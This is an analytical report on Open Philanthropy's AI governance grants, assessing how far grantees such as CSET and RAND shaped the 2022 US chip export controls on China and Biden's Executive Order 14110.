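# Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants: track record and policy influence

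## What Open Philanthropy funded and how its influence can be tested

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that researches charitable causes and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It directs more money to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. Some of that money funds work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Its grantees have worked on or near several major government decisions. The main ones are the October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 on AI, and the creation of national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments. Critics have accused the funder of undue influence over AI policy, and its chief executive has credited grantees with a part in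 some of these events. However, it is much harder to show that a grant changed a policy than to show that a grantee was involved in some way.

### History and money

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and now wanted to serve many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

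This arrangement limits what an outsider can trace. In its annual review of March 2025, Open Philanthropy put other donors' share at about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, and warned that its public grants database generally excludes their money. The gap is probably wider for governance. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (as lukeprog) to reject a commenter's estimate that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of all the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and said the estimate was wrong for his own team in particular. He also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that his team recommends such work to other donors. A search of the database will therefore miss some governance grants, probably including those that matter most under a Republican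 government.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and its funding has recently grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to pass $1 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of rough estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at about $400 million and that of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million.

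None of these totals covers only governance. The funder describes the $168 million and $351 million as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", and counts biosecurity separately. Technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The best figure for governance is the over $140 million that the AI Governance & Policy team moved in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's hiring notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. The $351 million probably includes some of that money, but the funder has not published the overlap.

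Most of this money also came too late to affect the 2022 chip controls or the 2023 executive order, so only the earlier grants could have influenced them.

### The strategy of 2020

The fullest public account of those earlier grants is Muehlhauser's December 2020 blog post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which sets out his priorities and lists every grant made partly for its hoped-for effect on AI governance. It lists 37 grants made since 2015, 17 of them in 2020. Muehlhauser guessed that governance was over 90% of the reason for 22 of the grants, including those to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and to the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff. He guessed that it was less than 35% of the reason for 11 others. Any total for "governance grants" in this period therefore depends on how one counts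 the mixed ones.

The post is about "transformative AI", which Muehlhauser defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. He describes four kinds of work that might improve the outcome. The first is research into how AI may develop and which policy goals would help, such as the work of GovAI, then a research group at Oxford. The second is research and advocacy for goals the funder already favours, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended. The third is field-building through scholarships and careers advice, and the fourth is training and advice for governments and companies. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of the policy goals he favoured because his views were still changing, so nobody can now grade the early grants against targets set in advance.

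Muehlhauser takes his model of success from 1991, when the collapsing Soviet Union held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on the security of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled its "astounding effect". After the briefing, Carter stayed to work with the senators' staff on a draft of what became the Nunn-Lugar Act. The act paid for former Soviet states to dismantle and secure their weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

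Muehlhauser concedes that his own grants might never match this. He accepts that risk under the policy of hits-based giving, in which the funder backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Under this policy, a low success rate is no objection in itself, as long as the portfolio contains some real hits. The obvious candidates are the chip controls, the executive order and the safety institutes.

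A weakness of the approach is what Muehlhauser calls sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

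In a footnote, Muehlhauser illustrates the problem with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. The table below shows how this changes if part of the 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The first two rows are his, and the third extends the example.

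| Chance of +100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Expected units | Cost per expected unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |

A 30% chance of harm quadruples the price of the same expected benefit, even though the chance of a big win stays at 40%. Without any risk of harm, the chance of success would have to fall from 40% to 10% to have the same effect. At a 40% chance of harm, the expected benefit is zero. Muehlhauser concludes that hits-based giving can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. A tally of policies won misses this difference, because a harmful policy would count as a hit.

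### Five questions for a claim of influence

The claim that a grant led to a good policy has several parts, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Did money reach the people or ideas involved? Grant records and dates can usually settle this. The payment has to come before the work, and the work before the decision.
2. Did those people or ideas shape the text? The best evidence is drafts, testimony from the officials who did the writing, and wording or numbers that appear in a grantee's paper first and in the rule afterwards.
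3. Would the policy have come anyway? Nobody can observe the world without the grants, but comparison helps. If officials had the plan before they met the grantee, or if governments with no grantees around them adopted much the same measure, the grants probably mattered less.
4. Did it last? Later revocations, amendments and enforcement records answer this.
5. Did it do good? This takes evidence of what the policy changed, plus a judgement about whether the change made a catastrophe less likely. Sign uncertainty belongs here, and so does most of the disagreement.

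Nunn-Lugar does very well on this test, but the foundations may only have improved and hastened a bill that was coming anyway. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Carter and William Perry recall that the two senators and their staff were already working on "a similar scheme" when Carter briefed them. Even then, the grants mattered, because with thousands of warheads loose in a disintegrating state, a few months could be worth a lot. But their counterfactual impact would be those months and improvements, rather than the whole programme. If the third question is still partly open for Muehlhauser's chosen model, it is unlikely to be settled for AI policy, where the public record is thinner.

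Much of the argument over Open Philanthropy's influence rests on career histories, in which someone worked at a funded think tank, later joined the government, and the government then did something the think tank had favoured. This is weak evidence because a government that wants a chip policy will hire people who know about chips, and a funder that wants research on chips will pay the same people, so the overlap would appear even if the money changed nothing. American think tanks such as CSET and RAND also routinely exchange staff with the government. A shared employer shows an opportunity for influence but leaves the second and third questions unanswered.

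The breadth of the grants makes the problem worse. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy deliberately funds people who disagree with one another. They mention two papers, both from groups it had funded, on whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. A funder with grants this varied will have a grantee connected to almost any outcome.

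### How the funder has graded itself

Open Philanthropy made its boldest claim in March 2024, five months after the executive order. Berger wrote that grantees had contributed to the order and to the UK's AI Safety Summit, listing both among events where the funder's role was "sometimes modest". He argued that without the funder's efforts to build the field, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and policymakers "would have been slower to act". This claim about timing is plausible, but Berger offered it as his opinion and did not point to any part of the order that a grantee had written.

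A year later, however, Open Philanthropy called policy progress in 2024 "disappointing", citing the veto of a California safety bill and Senate discussions that produced no legislation. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped provoke the backlash. That possibility matters for both the fourth and fifth questions, because a campaign that wins a policy but creates lasting opposition may set back its cause overall.

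Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), an essay for prospective donors, describes ten years of "wins" that no longer include Executive Order 14110. The export controls are also absent. The list includes the Cybench and LAB-Bench tests of dangerous capabilities, data from Epoch AI and CSET, research on securing AI hardware and model weights, and training programmes such as BlueDot Impact's courses, which have had more than 4,500 participants. Nearly everything on it is a product that a grantee made, so the funder can point to it without showing that a government changed its policy.

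The CEO letter of March 2026 is vaguer still about AI. It gives numbers for other causes: over 100,000 lives saved through health grants, better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals, and housing laws in New York and California that should allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. For AI, it says that the funder "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who later did important work in alignment, control and governance. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a hiring notice from July 2026, sought staff for a new team on American AI policy, but the only laws in its track record are about housing.

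So the funder is willing to claim credit for legislation, at least in housing, but it has not said why it doesn't do so in AI. Several explanations are possible. The October 2025 essay says that a policy group's sources of money affect its positioning and influence, so a public claim of credit could hurt the grantees. The press had already questioned the funder's influence in 2023. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which made it awkward to show donors. Staff may also doubt that the grants made the difference, or that the policies did good. We can't tell from the funder's silence which of these explanations are right, but Berger's 2024 statement makes it likely that the funder at some point thought its grantees had contributed to the order.

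In a forum post that he labelled a personal view, Muehlhauser, a senior person at Open Philanthropy, listed the chip export controls and the network of AI safety institutes among what was "arguably" concrete progress on the worst risks from AI. He attributed such progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He did not say how many of them Open Philanthropy had paid, and behind-the-scenes work leaves few drafts and little testimony for others to check.

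Open Philanthropy evaluates its grants internally. Its staff forecast the outcomes of grants they approve and keep track of the forecasts, but the March 2025 review that describes this practice gives no scores. For goals that are hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less informative and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. When it made a three-year grant to OpenAI in 2017, it planned an in-depth review at the end of the term. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, a forum user reported searching the funder's website and finding nothing. There also appears to be no published, formal evaluation of the governance grants by an outside body.

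## The October 2022 controls on chip exports to China

### What the rule restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the machinery for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the department, issued the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and justified it by citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance.

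*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. The data-exchange condition aimed the rule at chips that work together in data centres and excluded those in games consoles. Anyone selling a covered chip to China needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Nearly all advanced factories use American tools, so a Taiwanese factory could no longer make such chips for a Chinese designer.

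The rule also restricted equipment for making logic chips (the kind that perform calculations) at about 16 nanometres or below, equipment for making advanced memory chips, and the parts China would need to build such equipment itself. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. A separate control covered goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and 28 Chinese organisations already on a Commerce blacklist faced tighter limits. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that China could still make older chips for "washing machines and the like".

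Earlier controls had mostly targeted named companies or military buyers. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but CSIS reports that the centres kept getting them through shell companies. The 2022 rule stopped sales to everyone in China. The aim had also changed. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

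### CSET's money, research and people

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, is the main link between this rule and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. One goal was to prepare staff for "key roles within the policy community," so sending people into government was planned from the start. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.92 million. The three grants total $101.92 million, which is consistent with CSET's figure of more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025.

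Much of that money came too late to affect the rule. According to a 2026 history by the Carnegie Endowment, based on interviews with former officials, staff at the National Security Council (NSC) had settled their approach by the summer of 2021. The August grant arrived at about that time or later, and by then the key people had left CSET. At most $63 million came early enough to matter, and nearly all of that was the founding grant.

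The government's actions only partly matched CSET's proposals. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if democracies withheld specialised equipment. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers, to bar exports of advanced equipment. The 2022 rule barred these exports from the United States, and in January 2023 the two allies agreed to follow.

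On the chips themselves, however, CSET recommended much milder, targeted controls to keep advanced chips from the Chinese government and from dangerous uses. Flynn told a July 2020 event covered by Export Compliance Daily (2020) that "very narrow" controls could shut out the government while allowing civilian uses. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, written by Khan, proposed keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips, which requires someone to keep selling them, whereas the 2022 rule banned the best ones outright.

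Several of the researchers then went into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, including one that spanned the NSC and the science office. Tarun Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology, and Khan and Ben Buchanan also joined in 2021. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on more than two dozen current and former officials and reports that several of them saw Chhabra as a key architect of the controls.

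Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, is a weaker link between Open Philanthropy and the controls. He became a senior fellow at CSET in February 2022, when the first plan already existed. He publicly championed the controls and praised them to Congress in 2023, but he doesn't appear as a drafter in the inside accounts.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added detail from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. The documents show that Matheny recruited a CSET colleague, but not that Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work in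 the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the law and the ethics requirements, that he "answered only to President Biden" and his senior aides, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also suggested more broadly that the arrangement served the AI company Anthropic, a claim that is part of a later political fight over Open Philanthropy's network.

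Matheny left almost four months before the rule came out, but most of the planning took place while he was there. The dates below come from the grant pages, the Carnegie Endowment, The Wire China and the Washington Examiner.

| Date | CSET money and people | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million founding grant | |
| 2019–2020 | CSET begins its chip research | Trump administration restricts Huawei, then SMIC |
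| January 2021 | $8 million grant | |
| March 2021 | Matheny enters the White House | |
| Summer 2021 | $38.92 million grant (August) | Senior officials approve the NSC's technology strategy |
| Late 2021 | | First plan for the controls is ready |
| Early 2022 | | Biden signs off |
| June 2022 | Matheny leaves | |
| August 2022 | | Commerce privately tells Nvidia that its best chips need a licence |
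| October 2022 | | Commerce publishes the rule |

### Would the controls have come anyway?

Some controls on China's chip industry would plainly have been imposed anyway, because they already existed. Sheehan (2022) describes in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* how Washington persuaded the Dutch government in 2018 to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of Chinese factories. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei got round this by buying chips made in Asia, so in 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from supplying it. They also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Biden team inherited these legal tools and a bipartisan willingness to use them.

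The National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, also recommended export controls in 2021. Its research director, Chris McGuire, came from the State Department and then joined the NSC team that designed the rule. The commission's work is some evidence that the idea would have reached the White House without CSET, but the commission was only partly independent of CSET, because Matheny was one of its commissioners while he ran CSET and its reports cited CSET's research.

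The policy needed Sullivan's support, and Biden had told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. But Sullivan announced his doctrine of the largest possible lead more than a year after senior officials approved the NSC staff's strategy. The Carnegie Endowment explains that officials gave up the old goal because large numbers of older chips could soon match the computing power of newer ones for training AI. The former CSET researchers had brought that kind of argument with them, so the doctrine may have been partly their work.

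Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential non-government institutions working on these policies. He is not a wholly detached judge, because Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of commission chair Eric Schmidt, funded his analysis of the rule. The Carnegie Endowment gives a more specific example of influence. The Treasury Department argued that China would catch up regardless, and that it was better to keep the country dependent on American technology. Research by CSET and the commission directly addressed the first claim, as it indicated that China would struggle to build the necessary equipment.

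On chips, though, the Treasury was closer to CSET's published position than the rule was, since the Treasury and CSET both wanted China to stay dependent on imports. The ban on AI chips seems to have come from what CSET's former staff believed by 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says that he and others heading into the administration were convinced by 2020 research on how AI improves with more computing power, and then by the language model GPT-3. He had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that policymakers should worry about computing power rather than data. Evidence was also growing that chips were getting past targeted controls. Ryan Fedasiuk's CSET report *Silicon Twist*, for example, covered the Chinese military's purchases of American AI chips.

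So CSET probably influenced the chip ban more through its people than through its papers, which makes the effect of the grants harder to judge. Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency before CSET existed, and Buchanan was already teaching at Georgetown. A Democratic administration might well have hired both of them anyway. The grants more clearly paid for detailed work on the chip supply chain and brought these people together two years before they entered government. Buchanan says that on such a complicated subject, technical knowledge in a think tank is "a huge value above replacement". He is describing his own field, but the Treasury dispute partly supports his claim.

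I would separate three effects.

The grants probably did little to cause the crackdown on Chinese chipmaking, which was under way before CSET's alumni took office. They probably had more influence on the form it took, mainly by supplying people who thought AI chips were important enough to ban their sale to all of China. The grants may also have brought the ban forward. The rule came out weeks before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream concern, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100. Without a group already convinced that computing power mattered, a similar ban might have come a year or more later, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of chips.

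That estimate is a guess, and other things affected the date. Industry lobbying and disputes between departments delayed the plan for months. Then China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 with missile launches and military exercises, which one official told the Carnegie Endowment "enabled us to pull the trigger". Much of the inside account also comes from people with a stake in it. Buchanan now does some advising for Anthropic, and ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* introduces Chhabra as the company's head of national security policy.

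### What happened to the controls

The first version covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could legally sell China modified versions of its best chips, called the A800 and H800. In October 2023 Commerce banned those too, by replacing the test with one based on total performance and performance density, meaning performance relative to a chip's size. It also extended the controls to the overseas facilities of Chinese companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to use the density measure in 2022. If CSET's alumni deserve credit for the design of the controls, they also share responsibility for the loophole, which stayed open for a year.

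In December 2024 Commerce added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more equipment made abroad. In January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule. According to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), the rule would have imposed restrictions and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all countries except 18 close allies. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries. Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* that Buchanan defended the policy that April, but Commerce announced in May that it had rescinded the rule.

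The Washington Examiner is almost certainly referring to this when it says that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The wording is misleading in an article about Buchanan's part in the earlier controls, because the May 2025 decision did not repeal them. The administration's July 2025 AI plan did not propose removing existing controls, and called for new ones on components of chipmaking equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in September 2025, describes the second Trump administration as continuing the effort and showing early signs of expanding it.

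For chips, however, the administration has used its licensing power differently. In 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the Biden rules had allowed, and then in August agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 Estevez, who had left government, warned in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that allowing advanced chip exports would help China narrow the gap in AI. A licence requirement does little if officials grant the licences, a point Khan made to The Wire China about a proposal to sell China a weakened version of Nvidia's B300. He said buyers could make up for the weakness by buying more chips, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

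The controls on equipment, the part of the 2022 rule closest to CSET's published advice, have lasted better than the blanket chip ban, which went well beyond that advice. In August 2025 Commerce tightened the equipment controls by requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences for shipments to their Chinese subsidiaries.

### Did the controls slow China, and was that good?

The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer in China, though by how much is uncertain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of its needs. Estevez still described computing power as one of China's key constraints in January 2026. Both men had run or were running the policy, but Lutnick's figure is more persuasive because his administration was looking for reasons to relax the controls.

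A lot of hardware still reached China. Nvidia's revenue from China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk pointed out to Buchanan in an interview that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Smuggling brought in more hardware. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, written after the 2023 changes, estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China.

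Some of the smuggling evidence in that analysis comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which is a grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records one grant of $101,187, for a working group on military AI. Lennart Heim of RAND, another grantee, made the estimate that a B300 at half strength would still beat the H100. These links don't make the findings wrong, and grantees have not all taken the same side. CNAS (2023) published a case against the new policy that January, arguing that it was better to keep China dependent on American chips and retain the power to cut off supply.

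Sheehan had described this trade-off when the rule came out. Selling chips to China made it more capable but also kept its designers and factories working with foreign partners instead of one another. Sheehan predicted that a ban would hurt China badly for one to three years, but that alternative supplies would probably start to appear within four to ten. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that this was already happening. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he believed overly strict controls had helped Huawei come within two years of American chip design. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that China has lost access to important equipment but is investing more in its own chips and buying less from American firms. It is hard to tell how much of that investment the controls caused, since China was already trying to become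 self-reliant.

A more serious objection, for a funder concerned with catastrophic risk, is that the controls fed an arms race. They committed the United States to maximising its lead in a technology that both governments considered vital, and a rival that fears falling permanently behind has more reason to rush and less reason to cooperate on safety. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* recounts that China retaliated by banning the American chipmaker Micron's products from critical infrastructure and restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the controls were one of three disputes that had put US relations with China into a deepening crisis by late 2022.

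Open Philanthropy had raised this danger itself on the page for its founding grant to CSET. It warned that policymakers focus too much on technological superiority, and that its "single-minded pursuit" could make accidents and arms-race dynamics much worse. Three years later, people who had worked at CSET helped write a policy whose stated aim was the largest possible technological lead. Muehlhauser, who investigated that grant, has since listed the controls as arguably concrete progress on the worst AI risks. He may have decided that the benefits of a lead outweigh the dangers of a race, but he doesn't explain in that remark how he weighed them.

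Defenders of the controls reply that the race had already begun. China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chhabra told the Carnegie Endowment that the United States was at last "pushing back" in a technology war China had waged for decades. The rule did not end diplomacy either, since Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali five weeks later and agreed to resume talks on several subjects. A lead might even reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and test its systems without falling behind.

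That last argument works only if the country uses its lead in this way. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the policy is that it "buys us time", and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. But he described the competition this time was for as building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them in national security. Those are reasons to move faster, so using the lead for them would do little to answer the arms-race objection.

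## Executive Order 14110: drafting, revocation and political reaction

### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with jobs, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Open Philanthropy's grantees had most to do with section 4, which covered safety and security.

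Section 4 required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by deceiving the people overseeing it. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses) and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

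Until Commerce chose its own criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data. Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that 10²⁶ was several times more than any existing AI system had used. So the general limit probably covered no finished model when the order was signed, and it mattered only to the handful of companies that could afford to build something much larger. Section 4 also did not let the government stop any of them from releasing a model.

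### RAND's part in the drafting

Some of the evidence that RAND helped write the order comes from its chief executive, Jason Matheny. He said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December 2023, Politico reported on a recording of the meeting. Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that, according to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

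Both descriptions could be true, since officials can treat pages of draft text as recommendations and rewrite them. But Cruz overstated one point when he wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order. Matheny, as quoted by the Examiner, said only that RAND's work informed it. RAND has since made a larger claim about its influence. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo describes its AI centre as "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy", without tying the claim to a particular policy.

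Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) set out these recommendations on 19 September. Two concern gene synthesis, in which companies make custom DNA.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Reporting matches, but there is no security duty and the checks cover only foreigners |
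| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they use | Same number, weaker duty |
| Have independent assessors test models before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results; the Energy Department builds testing tools | Mostly missing |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Companies report to the government, with no safe harbour | Missing |
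| Make gene synthesis companies and machine makers verify their customers | The White House science office encourages customer screening; federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow its framework | Close, but works through funding |
| Screen synthetic DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequence screening, but sets no length | Close, but works through funding |

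Cruz is roughly right about the topics but wrong about the measures. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe model, while Biden asked companies to submit reports. Alstott had gone further in April 2023, when he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because it was not yet final. The order did not include licensing.

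The best textual evidence for RAND's influence is the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott proposed publicly 41 days before it appeared in the order. The match makes a shared origin likely but doesn't show who had the number first. Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office, and officials were probably well into drafting by September. He may have been repeating a number that he or someone else had already put in the draft.

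### Did the grants pay for it?

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to research risks from advanced AI and, Politico reported, another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both at his discretion. Either grant could have supported work that contributed to the order.

A third grant is much less likely to have done so. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million awarded in October 2023, without giving the day. Even an award on 1 October would have come after Alstott's testimony and only 29 days before the signing. Matheny allocated the money to a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a fund for policy research. Cruz cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy as evidence of RAND's connections, apparently by adding this grant to the one from April. If so, about two-thirds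 of his total came too late to pay for much of the drafting.

RAND hardly needed Open Philanthropy's help to get the government's attention. It had advised the government for 75 years and, as Alstott told the Senate, managed four federally funded research centres. Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked in the White House. The grants more plausibly let Matheny build up work on catastrophic AI risk faster than government contracts would have allowed. RAND's spokesperson said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions, but a funder can still affect policy by paying for more people to work on a subject.

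### Other sources of the order

The White House would have issued some executive order on AI anyway. ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream political issue, and by autumn 2023 the Senate was holding closed meetings with the heads of the main AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. Much of the reporting required by section 4 of the order covered steps that developers had just promised to take.

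The White House also had its own people and plans. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was working there on AI, and in 2022 the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the order cites as a foundation. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, a critical account, notes that the order was the longest executive order ever written, and RAND's six recommendations would fill about a page of it.

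Parts of section 4 also drew on earlier policy. The provisions on foreign cloud customers extended Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The provisions on gene synthesis required officials to build on existing government guidance. Without RAND, Biden would probably still have signed an order with a section on safety testing. RAND's most likely contributions were details within that section, such as the trigger based on computing power, the reporting of clusters and perhaps the funding condition for gene synthesis. Those details determined which companies had to report and what the government would learn.

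### Revocation and partial return

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies no longer had to tell the government about their training plans, security, red-teaming or computing clusters. These duties had lasted about a year. Commerce's deadline for imposing them was late January 2024, when the department said it was on track to meet its early deadlines, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024).

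The gene synthesis policy came back first. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. This was close to what Biden had ordered and to what Alstott had recommended.

Oversight of the models took longer to return. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump was considering an order to create a working group of officials and companies, and that his team was close to adopting many of Biden's policies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the plan as reviving government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. That comparison overstates Biden's order, which had required companies to report their own tests. A government review before release is closer to the Alstott recommendation that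 Biden left out.

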